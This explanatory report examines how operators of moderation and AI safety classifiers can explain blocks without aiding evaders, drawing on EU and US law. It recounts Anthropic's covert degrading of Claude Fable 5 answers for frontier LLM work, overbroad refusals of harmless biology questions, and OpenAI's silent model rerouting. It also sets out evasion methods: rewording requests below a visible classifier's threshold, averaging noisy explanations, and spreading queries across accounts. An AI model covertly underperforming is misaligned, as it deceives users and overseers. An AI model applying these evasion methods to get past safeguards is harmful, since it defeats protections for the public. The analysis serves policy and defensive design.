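Article 24(5) also requires online platforms to submit their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission runs. Both researchers and evaders can search it to see how platforms apply their rules. A platform that named the decisive cue in every statement would publish those cues in bulk, which gives platforms a motive to write vaguely.

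### The exemption for bulk spam

The Act addresses the risk of abuse mainly by exempting "deceptive high-volume commercial content" from the requirement to give a statement of reasons. Its preamble describes this as content that someone spreads by intentionally manipulating the service, for example with bots or fake accounts. A scammer who posts thousands of fake offers from automated accounts therefore has no right to a statement of reasons.

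The exemption covers only content that is deceptive, high-volume and commercial. Messages that a scammer writes by hand to a few victims are deceptive and commercial, but not high-volume. Someone who repeatedly disguises hate speech to get it past a classifier isn't posting commercial content. Both have a right to reasons, even if they intend to use them to evade detection.

The exemption also depends on what the content is, but the platform knows only what its classifier predicts. If the classifier mistakes the plumber's offer for part of a spam campaign, she still has a right to a statement, but the platform will think it doesn't owe her one, and she may never learn that her post has disappeared. Error rates matter more for spam decisions than for most others because the mistakes are less likely to produce complaints.

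### Appeals

A classifier can remove a post by itself, but Article 20 requires online platforms to let users complain about the decision for free for at least six months after being told of it. The platform must reverse the decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and must send a reasoned answer. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not base them solely on automated means.

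This lets the operator correct mistakes without disclosing every cue. A moderator who handles the plumber's appeal can see that her account is new, open the link, and restore the post. The plumber doesn't need to know how much her account's age contributed to the decision, but she does need enough information to send the right evidence, so an appeal can't replace the statement of reasons.

An evader can also appeal, and might treat each answer as another query. Microsoft has complained of a similar problem with spammers gaming its support desk. The European Union anticipated this kind of abuse, and Article 23 requires platforms, after a warning, to suspend the handling of complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. But the rule applies to each person separately, so an evader with several accounts could spread his complaints among them.

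A user who loses an appeal can turn to a certified dispute body outside the platform. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases, and its decision isn't binding. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless the user manifestly acted in bad faith.

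Micro and small enterprises are exempt from these appeal rules and from the database, but they still have to send statements of reasons.

### Published error rates

Article 15 requires larger services to publish a moderation report at least once a year. For automated moderation, the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", along with the purposes of the automation and any safeguards. It must also give the number of complaints and reversals.

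Cofone and Strandburg proposed using error rates to judge whether an organisation's fear of gaming is credible. Article 15 supplies part of that evidence, but it doesn't expressly require separate rates for wrongful removals and missed violations. Suppose a platform checks a million posts, of which 10,000 break its rules. Its classifier removes 5,000 of these and also removes 5,000 permitted posts. The overall error rate is only 1%, even though half the removals are wrong. Reversals on appeal help reveal the problem only if the people affected complain.

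Under Article 42, the largest platforms must also break down their accuracy indicators by official EU language, though this carries a small risk of helping evaders find a classifier's weak spots.

### Automated decisions under data protection law

When software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Removing one post may not have a significant enough effect, but closing an account that provides someone's income could.

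The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

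An expert appointed by a Vienna court recommended a much fuller disclosure, including the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her verify this, the company would also have to provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule over the surrounding year.

The Court of Justice didn't adopt this list as a general standard. It held that the customer had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her personal data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would achieve this. The company had to explain the calculation despite its complexity.

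The words "actually applied" legally require the explanation to be faithful, so a plausible reason that played no role in the decision would not be enough. If the assessment sent to the mobile operator differed from the one the customer saw, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which in content moderation can give an evader the information he needs. The risk depends on which feature the explanation discloses. A platform could safely tell a user that it would have kept his account open if he had one confirmed violation instead of three, since he can't erase his history. But if it told him that an account one month older would have passed, he would know how long to wait with his next account.

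The Court also ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or court. That body then weighs secrecy against the right to an explanation and decides how much the person may see. The Court found an Austrian provision incompatible with the GDPR because it settled the outcome in advance, generally denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

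A trade secret must have commercial value because it is secret. The cues in a scam filter might meet this definition, but the Court didn't consider whether the risk of evasion is a separate reason to withhold them. An operator could argue that fraud victims are among the "others" whose rights the GDPR protects. Under the judgment's reasoning, that argument would call for a case-by-case assessment and would not justify a blanket refusal to explain.

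### The Uber and Ola judgments

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had dealt with the fraud argument more directly in three judgments of April 2023. Drivers in London, supported by their union, wanted to know how the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used algorithms to assign rides, set fares and calculate the probability that a driver was committing fraud. In one case, Uber had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without any personal contact, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), and the drivers lost substantial income.

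Uber and Ola Cabs invoked trade secrets and argued that disclosing information about the fraud allegations would undermine their platforms' security, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* (2023). (Despite that headline, the judgments concerned access to data.) The court rejected both arguments and largely granted the drivers' requests, though it refused one driver's.

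For content classifiers, the reasoning matters more than the result. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that Dutch law allows a company to refuse access in order to protect the rights of others, but only if the refusal is necessary and proportionate. Withholding everything was neither, because the companies could give partial information and still protect their secrets. They had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons.

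This is the closest these European rulings come to requiring a feature attribution. A platform that closed an account because of a scam score might have to say that payment links counted most, followed by account age. It would not necessarily have to give each feature's exact attribution, or the age at which an account stops looking suspicious. For a linear classifier, exact attributions can reveal every weight, while a rough order cannot.

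The information Uber provided next did not satisfy the court. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records a further ruling that October, which ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each additional day.

The Amsterdam court limited the right to decisions made solely by automated means, which leaves a large gap. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision. He prefers the position of Austria's data protection authority, which granted a request in 2020 although the decision wasn't fully automated. Under the court's reading, a platform can avoid this duty by giving a moderator real power to overrule the classifier, but not by having a moderator merely approve its output. The platform would still owe a statement of reasons under the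 Digital Services Act, which applies whether or not a person took part.

### A clause about manipulation

An older EU regulation, adopted in 2019 to protect businesses that sell through online platforms, requires platforms and search engines to disclose the main parameters that determine how they rank goods and websites. But under Article 5(6), they don't have to disclose their algorithms or any information that would with reasonable certainty enable people to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results.

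"Reasonable certainty" is a demanding standard. Almost any detail might help somebody manipulate rankings, but that possibility isn't enough to justify withholding it. The clause also concerns ranking, so a platform can't simply apply it to a notice about a removed post. It shows that EU lawmakers knew how to write an exception for manipulation, yet they put no equivalent in Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, apart from the exemption for bulk spam.

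In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the 2019 regulation as part of a wider effort to simplify digital law. The European Parliament and the member states had to agree to the proposal, so an operator should check whether the clause is still in force before relying on it.

### The United States

Texas and Florida both passed laws in 2021 that require large social media platforms to explain individual removals. Texas's HB 20 requires a platform to tell the user why it removed the content and to allow an appeal. Florida's SB 7072 goes further, requiring written notice within seven days that includes a "thorough rationale" and a thorough explanation of any algorithm that flagged the content. Read literally, this could require platforms to disclose more about the classifier than any of the European rules do.

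Trade associations for the platforms challenged both laws under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The central question about the duty to explain was whether it would burden platforms so heavily that it discouraged them from moderating. In 2022 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit found that Florida's duty probably would, citing damages of up to $100,000 per claim and vague words such as "thorough". Later that year, the Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas duty, finding that the platforms had not shown an undue burden.

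Much of the disagreement comes from the scale of moderation. A trial court in the Texas case noted that YouTube removed 1.16 billion comments in three months of 2021. YouTube might be able to send a short automated notice for each removal, but thoroughly explaining the algorithm's role in each would take much more work.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both appeal judgments and sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of services and activities that each law might cover. It told them to ask, for each type of content decision that the explanation duties cover, whether the required disclosures unduly burden the platform's expression. It did not decide whether the Texas or Florida duty passes that test.

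The risk of evasion could count as one of the burdens in this analysis if explanations made a platform's own moderation less effective. But evasion risk is not the test itself, and a short reason that helps evaders could still be easy to provide.

### How much detail can an operator withhold?

Neither the Digital Services Act nor the GDPR allows an operator to withhold all information that might help someone evade its classifier. The table shows how their wording and the judgments apply to the removal of the plumber's post. The last column applies only if the decision was solely automated and significantly affected her.

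| Detail | Digital Services Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| The rule she broke | Required | Usually necessary to explain the result |
| The link that led to the removal | Required if the platform relied on it | Required if it was part of the personal data used |
| The age of her account | Arguably required if the platform relied on it | Required if used, unless an authority or court allows the platform to withhold it |
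| Exact weights or attributions | Not listed | Not necessarily required, though the main factors and their rough weight may be |
| A version that would have passed | Not listed | One possible way to explain the decision |
| The complete algorithm | Not listed | Not generally required, and not sufficient as an explanation |

Account age is the hardest entry. Article 17 requires platforms to state the "facts and circumstances relied on", which seem to include account age. But the statement need only be as specific as is "reasonably possible under the given circumstances", and an operator could argue that a serious risk of fraud is one of those circumstances. That argument is stronger for withholding the exact age limit than for withholding the fact that account age counted, because a notice that mentioned only the link would mislead the plumber.

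## Why did Anthropic first hide, then disclose, when a safeguard had fired?

Anthropic hid one of the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 because it expected a hidden safeguard to interfere with fewer legitimate requests than a visible one. The day after launch, it announced a visible replacement, after researchers objected that they could no longer tell whether the model was giving them its best answer. The company explained both decisions publicly, so outsiders can examine its reasoning, but they have little data to test it.

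### The launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use. Because anyone can use Fable 5, Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training another model on Fable's output). When one fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and Anthropic told the user.

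Another safeguard covered "frontier LLM development" (work on the most advanced language models), such as designing chips for machine learning or building the systems that spread training over many chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card's description of this safeguard: it "will not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective. Anthropic could change the prompt before it reached the model, add a steering vector (numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or use a version of the model with a small part retrained.

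A longer extract in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) includes the assurance that "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests". A flagged user would therefore have seen what looked like an ordinary answer.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those figures imply a heavy effect on a few customers. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and received all the weakened answers, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their traffic. They were probably larger than average, which would lower the share.

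Anthropic said it worried that Fable would speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good protection. It admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a classifier could also stop people willing to break those terms.

### The objections

The critics objected to both the secrecy and the restriction itself. Nathan Lambert, who builds open language models, made both objections in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, even oversensitive ones. But he called a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" misaligned, and wrote that he couldn't trust Fable in his own field. He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier and a visible downgrade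 here too. The different treatment made him suspect the company was protecting its lead.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported other reactions. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would concentrate power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former co-lead of Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, imagined a model that turned "a bit dumb" whenever research on a disease reached a step involving AI.

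Anthropic had written that the safeguard was narrow, so it may never have affected the kind of medical research Neyshabur had in mind. But a researcher who got a poor answer could not have found out whether the safeguard had caused it. Critics also worried that academics who unknowingly tested a weakened Fable would publish wrong results, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

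### The reversal

Late on Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic announced that flagged requests about frontier LLM development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Willison's second post, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), quotes the company's apology and its admission that invisibility was "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and recorded the change in its changelog.

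This answered the complaint about secrecy but not the one about the restriction itself. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it didn't fully restore trust. Mowshowitz considered the matter mostly solved and thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep rivals from using Fable to build competing models. He also reported that Ball now gave the company credit for correcting itself quickly.

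### Why a visible safeguard might have to be broader

Anthropic said it originally chose invisible safeguards because visible ones "can be probed, so they have to be robust, which takes time". It argued that invisible safeguards could be aimed more narrowly, so it could launch quickly "with very few false positives".

The first half of the argument is that an evader learns less from each attempt when the safeguard is hidden. If he sees a switch to Opus, he knows at once that the classifier fired, so he can change the request and try again. Mowshowitz calls this handing everyone an "oracle". If the safeguard secretly weakens the answer instead, he has to judge whether the answer is worse than it should be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable normally completes a certain kind of task 80% of the time and the safeguard lowers this to 60%. An evader who knew both rates would need about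 54 attempts to tell whether the safeguard was active, with a 5% chance of error either way, compared with one attempt when the switch is visible.

Users can still detect hidden weakening. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which a careful user might have noticed. The company had also disclosed the safeguard's existence in the system card, so evaders knew to look for it and honest users had reason to worry about it.

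Imagine a classifier that scores requests from 0 to 1. Requests above 0.9 are clearly prohibited. The operator can set the threshold at 0.9 if users can't see when the classifier fires, because someone whose request scores 0.92 doesn't know that a small change would help. If users can see it fire, that person can reword the request until it scores 0.88 and get the full answer. To prevent this, the operator might lower the threshold to 0.6, which also catches many harmless requests that score between 0.6 and 0.9.

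The logic is sound, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much broader the visible safeguard had to be. The company's spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. By September, however, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* listed frontier LLM development among the three categories with the lowest false positive rates. The page gives no figures, but the ranking suggests that a visible safeguard need not have an unusually high false positive rate.

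The claim about very few false positives is also hard to assess. If the estimate that 0.03% of traffic was affected is right, false positives made up at most 0.03% of traffic. But the estimate doesn't measure what share of the weakened answers went to people doing nothing wrong.

Counting false positives also leaves out how much harm each one does. A researcher who gets a labelled answer from Opus can discount it, rephrase the question or use another product, while one who gets a secretly weakened answer may build on it for weeks. Mowshowitz adds that secret changes harm even people whose requests the safeguard never touched. He argues that making users worry about 3% of their queries because 0.03% might be altered is worse than visibly downgrading 0.3%. His figures are only illustrative, but they show how ten times as many interventions could still be an improvement.

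No public measurement compares evasion before and after the change, and a simple comparison would not show whether disclosure affected it. The hidden version lasted a few days at most. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that US export controls then led the company to suspend the model for everyone on 12 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported its return on 1 July. The reversal also gave flagged users both a notice and an answer from a different model. Any change in evasion could have come from the notice, the different model, or different people using Fable after the suspension.

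### Blocked biology questions

The visible classifiers did stop many harmless requests. *Understanding AI* reports that on 10 June the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though Anthropic soon fixed that case. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

Coding performance also suffered. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line programming tasks, 20.9% of Fable's attempts triggered a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable scored 84.3% overall, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's early data had shown no fallback in more than 95% of sessions, so an average across all users is a poor guide to how often a programmer will trigger the classifiers.

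These complaints fit Anthropic's claim that visible safeguards have to be broad, but they don't prove it, because the company had other reasons for breadth in biology. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it intentionally launched with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A hidden biology classifier built in the same hurry might have been just as broad but drawn fewer complaints, because nobody would have seen it fire.

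On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", its rules about which content to allow, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts for feedback on the changes, produced new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier. Users should now see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, lab results or school biology.

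The switch remained visible throughout, so a visible safeguard can become much narrower if the operator has time to improve it. This supports the part of Anthropic's argument about time, but it weakens the case for permanent secrecy, since some of the extra false positives came from an unfinished classifier.

Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but didn't publish how often it misses such requests. A classifier can cause fewer fallbacks just by letting more requests through, so the 85% figure alone doesn't show that the new one is better at telling which requests to flag.

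Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only when the content is outside the area it chose to restrict. It still restricts virology, toxicology and molecular design because people can use them for good or harm. Its figures may therefore include a legitimate drug researcher's blocked question as a correct detection.

### What Anthropic tells people now

Anthropic publishes the four areas in which Fable can fall back to another model: offensive cybersecurity, a large part of dual-use biology, distillation, and a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks. Its apps show a notice when the model switches and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, a newer model than the one used at launch. If a user turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

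The help page doesn't describe any notice that identifies which words triggered a block. The classifiers check everything that reaches the model, including files, web search results and memory from earlier conversations, so text a user never typed can trigger a block. She may have to guess whether the problem was her question or a passage in an attachment.

The page suggests that "Editing your previous message before retrying often helps". This is sensible advice for someone whose harmless question set off the classifier, but editing is also the first thing an evader would try. Anthropic seems to have accepted the risk of helping evaders as part of having a visible safeguard.

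Developers receive more structured information. Anthropic documents five category codes: "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm", "reasoning_extraction" for attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning, and "general_harms" for other prohibited uses. A refusal that fits no named category comes without a code or an explanation. Anthropic also warns that benign machine learning work can trigger "frontier_llm", so a researcher who gets this code knows which restriction blocked her request and that the block may be a mistake.

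If a developer has set up automatic fallback, the API keeps a record of a refused conversation for about an hour and usually sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model. The response still names the model that answered. Skipping the original model saves the developer from paying for attempts that would probably fail again. It might also slow down an evader who edits and resends a request within one conversation, because they no longer learn whether each new version would have passed.

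People with a legitimate need can apply for wider access in some fields. Security professionals can use the Cyber Verification Program, which covers Opus models, and life scientists have a separate programme that includes Mythos. The help page lists no equivalent for people who study language models. They can report a mistaken block through the feedback button, but this leaves much of Lambert's original problem unsolved.

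### OpenAI's notices

OpenAI had faced a similar complaint four months earlier. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, published on 5 February 2026, it warned that classifiers on its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex might affect legitimate security work. When the classifiers detected suspicious activity, they sent requests to GPT-5.2, which had weaker cybersecurity skills.

A week later, a paying user complained in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, that this was happening silently. The model had suddenly slowed down and felt different, so the user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. OpenAI hadn't designed the switch to be undetectable, since the model's name appeared in the logs, but few users would have looked there.

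According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page, the company remedied this by having a test version of Codex's command-line program display a message when it rerouted a request, and promised the same for its other Codex apps within days. Users could report mistakes with a feedback command or verify their identity to regain access. The page is undated, so it is unclear whether complaints prompted the notices or OpenAI had already planned them.

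OpenAI also planned to replace most account-level checks, which respond to a user's overall activity, with checks on single requests. In June, when it was introducing GPT-5.6, it still used both. On its help page for that model, OpenAI quotes the notice users see: "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time." The user can wait or retry with a faster, less capable model, and OpenAI states that this control won't switch models without telling the user. If the check fails, the user sees only "This content can’t be shown".

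A user who sends many risky-looking requests in a short time can temporarily have every request checked, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. This makes the notice less useful to an evader, who can't tell whether his latest wording or his recent history caused it. An honest user can't tell either, and might rewrite a harmless question several times when her earlier requests caused the notice. According to the help page, a notice doesn't by itself mean that a user broke the rules.

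OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a harsher response for software built on the company's API. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI can temporarily revoke access to the model, and requests return the error code "cyber_policy".

| Where the person meets the safeguard | What the notice reveals | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude apps | The model switched, and which model answered | Edit and retry, turn off switching, send feedback |
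| Claude API | Usually a category and a short explanation | Retry on another model in most categories |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 | A check is running, or the content can't be shown | Wait, try a faster model if offered, contact support |
| OpenAI API, cybersecurity models | An error code | Wait for access to return, or appeal to support |

The API rules can also cause one customer to lose access because of another's behaviour. If a company doesn't give each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off the whole company when one user's requests look suspicious. With separate identifiers, OpenAI can restrict only that user, after human review and warnings. A company that wants access back before the seven-day limit ends has to contact support, but the error code gives it little information to use in an appeal except that OpenAI suspected a cybersecurity risk.

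## How can an explanation be released so that it helps its reader more than an evader?

An operator can leave detail out of an explanation, make it less precise, limit how often people can ask for it, or build a classifier whose reasons are less useful to an evader. It can also give different readers different explanations. Each of these measures has some drawback for honest readers.

### Leaving out detail

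The simplest measure is coarsening, which means working out a full explanation but sending only part of it. For the plumber's blocked invoice, the operator could choose between these forms:

| Form | What the sender receives | What an honest sender loses | What an evader can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason code | "Suspected payment fraud" | Any idea of what to fix | The category, and whether an edit changes it |
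| Highlighted passage | The sentence that asks for payment through the link | Which words in it counted most | A short passage to rewrite |
| Top few features | Shortened link, "urgent" | Smaller influences, and anything in her favour | A list of what to change first |
| Rounded values | Shortened link +0.4, "urgent" +0.2 | Small differences between features | Almost everything in the exact values |

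An operator with eight reason codes can give only eight different answers, while one that returns an ordered list of three words from a 50-word message can give 117,600. Having fewer possible answers limits what an evader can learn from each reply, but a single answer can still be very useful to him. For example, he learns the cue from the code "shortened link" but would have to guess it from "suspected payment fraud".

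A highlighted passage narrows the evader's search. If one word out of 50 is decisive and the passage contains ten words, he can test ten words instead of 50, or rewrite the whole passage. The passage helps the plumber almost as much as a full attribution would, because she can read it and see how it relates to the rule.

A list of top features can mislead an honest sender if it mentions only the link when her account's age also counted. The operator can at least add that other signals contributed. A bare ranking may not be safe to release either. Attributions helped attackers evade malware classifiers, although rankings made no clear difference to attackers copying tabular classifiers.

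Rounding the attributions protects a classifier from being copied less than it seems to. The linear classifier discussed earlier had weights of 3, 1 and 0.5, which a recipient who knew the averages could recover from the attributions 2.4, 0.5 and 0.3. Rounded to the nearest 0.5, the attributions become 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the same calculation gives weights of about 3.1, 1 and 0.8. Although the third weight is badly wrong, a copy built from these weights still makes the same decision as the original for all eight possible messages if the notice also includes the score.

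Rounding a score hinders evasion more if the steps are wide. If the service reports only "high" for every score above 0.7, a scammer who lowers his score from 0.91 to 0.74 can't tell from the reply that it fell. Steps this wide wouldn't suit a moderation service that sells scores to developers who choose their own thresholds, because those developers need finer scores.

Coarser explanations can also protect training data. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) found that SHAP explanations of images revealed less about which pictures a classifier had trained on when SHAP divided each picture into fewer segments. The explanations also became less stable, changing more when the picture changed slightly.

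### Adding noise

An operator can also add a random number to each attribution before sending it. Suppose the true values are 0.40 for the link and 0.30 for the word "urgent", and the operator adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each. The word will then appear to count for more than the link in about 36% of replies.

If each reply contains fresh noise, the scammer can ask repeatedly and average the replies, which reduces the noise to 0.2/√n after n replies. With 100 replies it falls to 0.02, a fifth of the gap, and the average will almost certainly put the link first. He needs 22 replies to get the order right 95% of the time. The plumber asks once and gets the full noise, so this measure harms her more than him.

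The operator can fix the noise for each input, for example by calculating it from the message and a secret key. Resubmitting the same message then returns the same reply, so averaging exact repeats doesn't remove the noise. But if the scammer changes the greeting, the filter adds new noise, although the true attributions have hardly changed. Averaging the replies to 100 near-duplicates therefore works almost as well as averaging 100 independent replies to one message.

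Giving similar messages the same noise would stop this, but it would also let an evader learn what an edit changed, which is mostly what he wants to know. He could subtract the reply for one version of his message from the reply for another, and the noise would cancel out.

An explanation with added noise may also give the wrong feature as the main reason, whereas one coarsened by rounding or shortening only leaves out detail. Giving the wrong reason is hard to reconcile with a legal duty to explain the procedure actually applied.

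### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a formal limit on how much a randomised output can depend on one piece of data. A method A satisfies it with privacy budget ε if, for any two inputs x and x′ that count as neighbours and any set of outputs O:

Pr[A(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(x′) ∈ O]

With an ε of 0.1, no result is more than about 1.1 times as likely under one input as under the other, so an observer can hardly tell which input produced it. With an ε of 8, the ratio can be nearly 3,000, so the guarantee is much weaker.

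The choice of x and x′ determines what the guarantee protects. In differentially private training, they are two sets of training data that differ in one record, so the classifier can't reveal much about any single record. Oksuz and colleagues point out that an explanation computed only from such a classifier keeps the same guarantee. If the explanation also uses private background messages, as SHAP often does, those messages need separate protection.

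Differential privacy does very little against evasion because it hides individual records while preserving general patterns, which are what an evader wants. For example, a filter learns from thousands of messages that shortened links are suspicious, and it would learn the same thing if any one of those messages were missing.

Private training can also make a classifier and its explanations worse. In Ben Hmida and colleagues' comparison, it reduced the performance of three image classifiers by 2.5% to 10%, with an ε of 8 to 10. Oksuz and colleagues describe another study in which practical settings reduced leakage about the training data but could substantially damage both the classifier and its explanations.

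An operator can apply the same idea to counterfactual explanations. *Privacy Implications of Explainable AI in Data-Driven Systems* (Ezzeddine, 2024) describes building differential privacy into the model that generates them, so that its suggestions depart from the statistical patterns of the confidential data. This may protect the people in the data, but any suggestion that works for the plumber is still a version of the message that the filter lets through, so an evader could use it too.

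### Query limits and account checks

A limit on replies hinders an evader who needs many of them more than an honest sender who needs one. If a service gives each account ten replies a day, testing the removal of each word in a 50-word message takes 51 replies, or six days. An evader with ten accounts can do it in less than a day. Oksuz and colleagues note that some attacks need so few queries that they resemble ordinary use.

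Limiting only the explanations achieves little if an evader can still get unlimited scores and compute explanations from them. Protecting only the scores can fail too. A defence called MemGuard scrambles a classifier's confidence scores to hide which records were in the training data, but leaves its explanations unchanged. Attackers who also used the explanations could still identify those records with an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885, where guessing gives 0.5. An operator therefore has to limit every kind of reply that changes when the message changes.

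Account checks make extra accounts harder to get. The operator might ask for a phone number, a payment card or proof of a registered business before giving a detailed explanation. This suits a marketplace, where sellers expect to identify themselves, much better than a discussion forum, where someone who posts anonymously about an abusive employer would have to give up her anonymity to get one.

The operator can also limit explanations for each blocked message. It could give a detailed explanation the first time it blocks a message and only a reason code when the same sender submits something very similar. The plumber would still get the details she needs to correct her message, but the scammer couldn't see how each edit changes the explanation. If the plumber's first correction fails, she would get only a reason code, so she needs a way to reach a moderator.

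### Classifiers that rely less on easily changed features

Another option is to make the reason less useful to an evader. Instead of penalising shortened links, a scam filter could follow them and check whether the payment page names the business that sent the invoice. The notice could then read, "The payment page does not name your business." The plumber can correct the page, but the scammer has to obtain a payment page in a plausible name, because pasting in a longer link no longer works.

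The new check has drawbacks even for people who never ask for an explanation. Following every link takes time and computing power, and the filter may wrongly block self-employed people who take payments under their own names. A scammer could still pass the check by taking over a real business's account. In the bot-detection experiment described earlier, choosing the model more carefully left far fewer predictions open to gaming but made the classifier slightly less accurate.

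### What researchers have tested

None of the published evaluations of these measures tested evasion of text moderation. Most concern attackers who want to copy a classifier or learn about its training data. *XRand* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2022) studies a backdoor attack, in which the attacker plants altered files in a malware classifier's training data so that the classifier later passes malware carrying a particular pattern. Explanations help the attacker choose that pattern.

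| Measure | Attack tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| XRand, which swaps important features | Backdoor in a malware classifier, guided by explanations | Attack success fell from 77.8% to 10.2% |
| DeepLeak, which adjusts explanation settings or clips, masks and adds noise to attributions | Finding out which images were in the training data | Leakage fell by 46.5% to 95%, with an average utility loss of at most 3.3% |
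| Small perturbation of explanations | Extraction of image classifiers | The copy's accuracy changed by 0.49 and 0.65 percentage points |
| Differentially private counterfactuals | Extraction of tabular classifiers | Agreement with the original fell towards the level reached without counterfactuals |
| Faithful Defense, which gives logical explanations | Extraction | The explanations revealed less of the decision boundary and remained faithful |

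The last three results come from Oksuz and colleagues' review.

XRand takes the ten features that count most towards a file being harmless and randomly swaps them with features from the next 50, favouring swaps that damage the explanation least. Nguyen and colleagues decide the swaps once and apply them to every explanation, so an attacker can't remove them by averaging. The guarantee comes from a form of differential privacy, with a privacy budget (ε) of 1 for the result in the table. If the ten features share that budget equally, the formula allows each to keep its place at most about 2% of the time, so the defence misreports nearly all the features this attacker wants.

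Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations remained about as faithful as before. Their test erased the top 20% of features, about 470 of 2,351, and measured how much the classifier's output changed. Swaps within the top 60 would hardly affect such a test, but a sender who reads only the first three features would notice them.

The choice of which features to alter matters even more in content moderation. XRand alters the features in an explanation that made a file look harmless and leaves those that made it look malicious. A blocked sender and an evader both want to know what counted against the message. An operator could alter those features instead, but would then give the blocked sender a false reason.

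DeepLeak, by Ben Hmida and colleagues, tested 15 explanation methods on three image datasets. It measured the share of training images an attacker could identify while wrongly picking only one in a thousand of the other images. On CIFAR-10, this share fell from 5.04% to zero for SHAP and from 10.26% to 0.12% for LIME. These reductions are large, but they have no formal guarantee.

"Utility" in this study means stability under small changes to the image. The 3.3% loss is an average, and one method lost 8.36% on one dataset. More importantly, stability doesn't show whether an explanation helps anyone, since an explanation that was identical for every image would be perfectly stable but useless. In one test on traffic signs, adding noise alone made the explanations 88% more stable by this measure.

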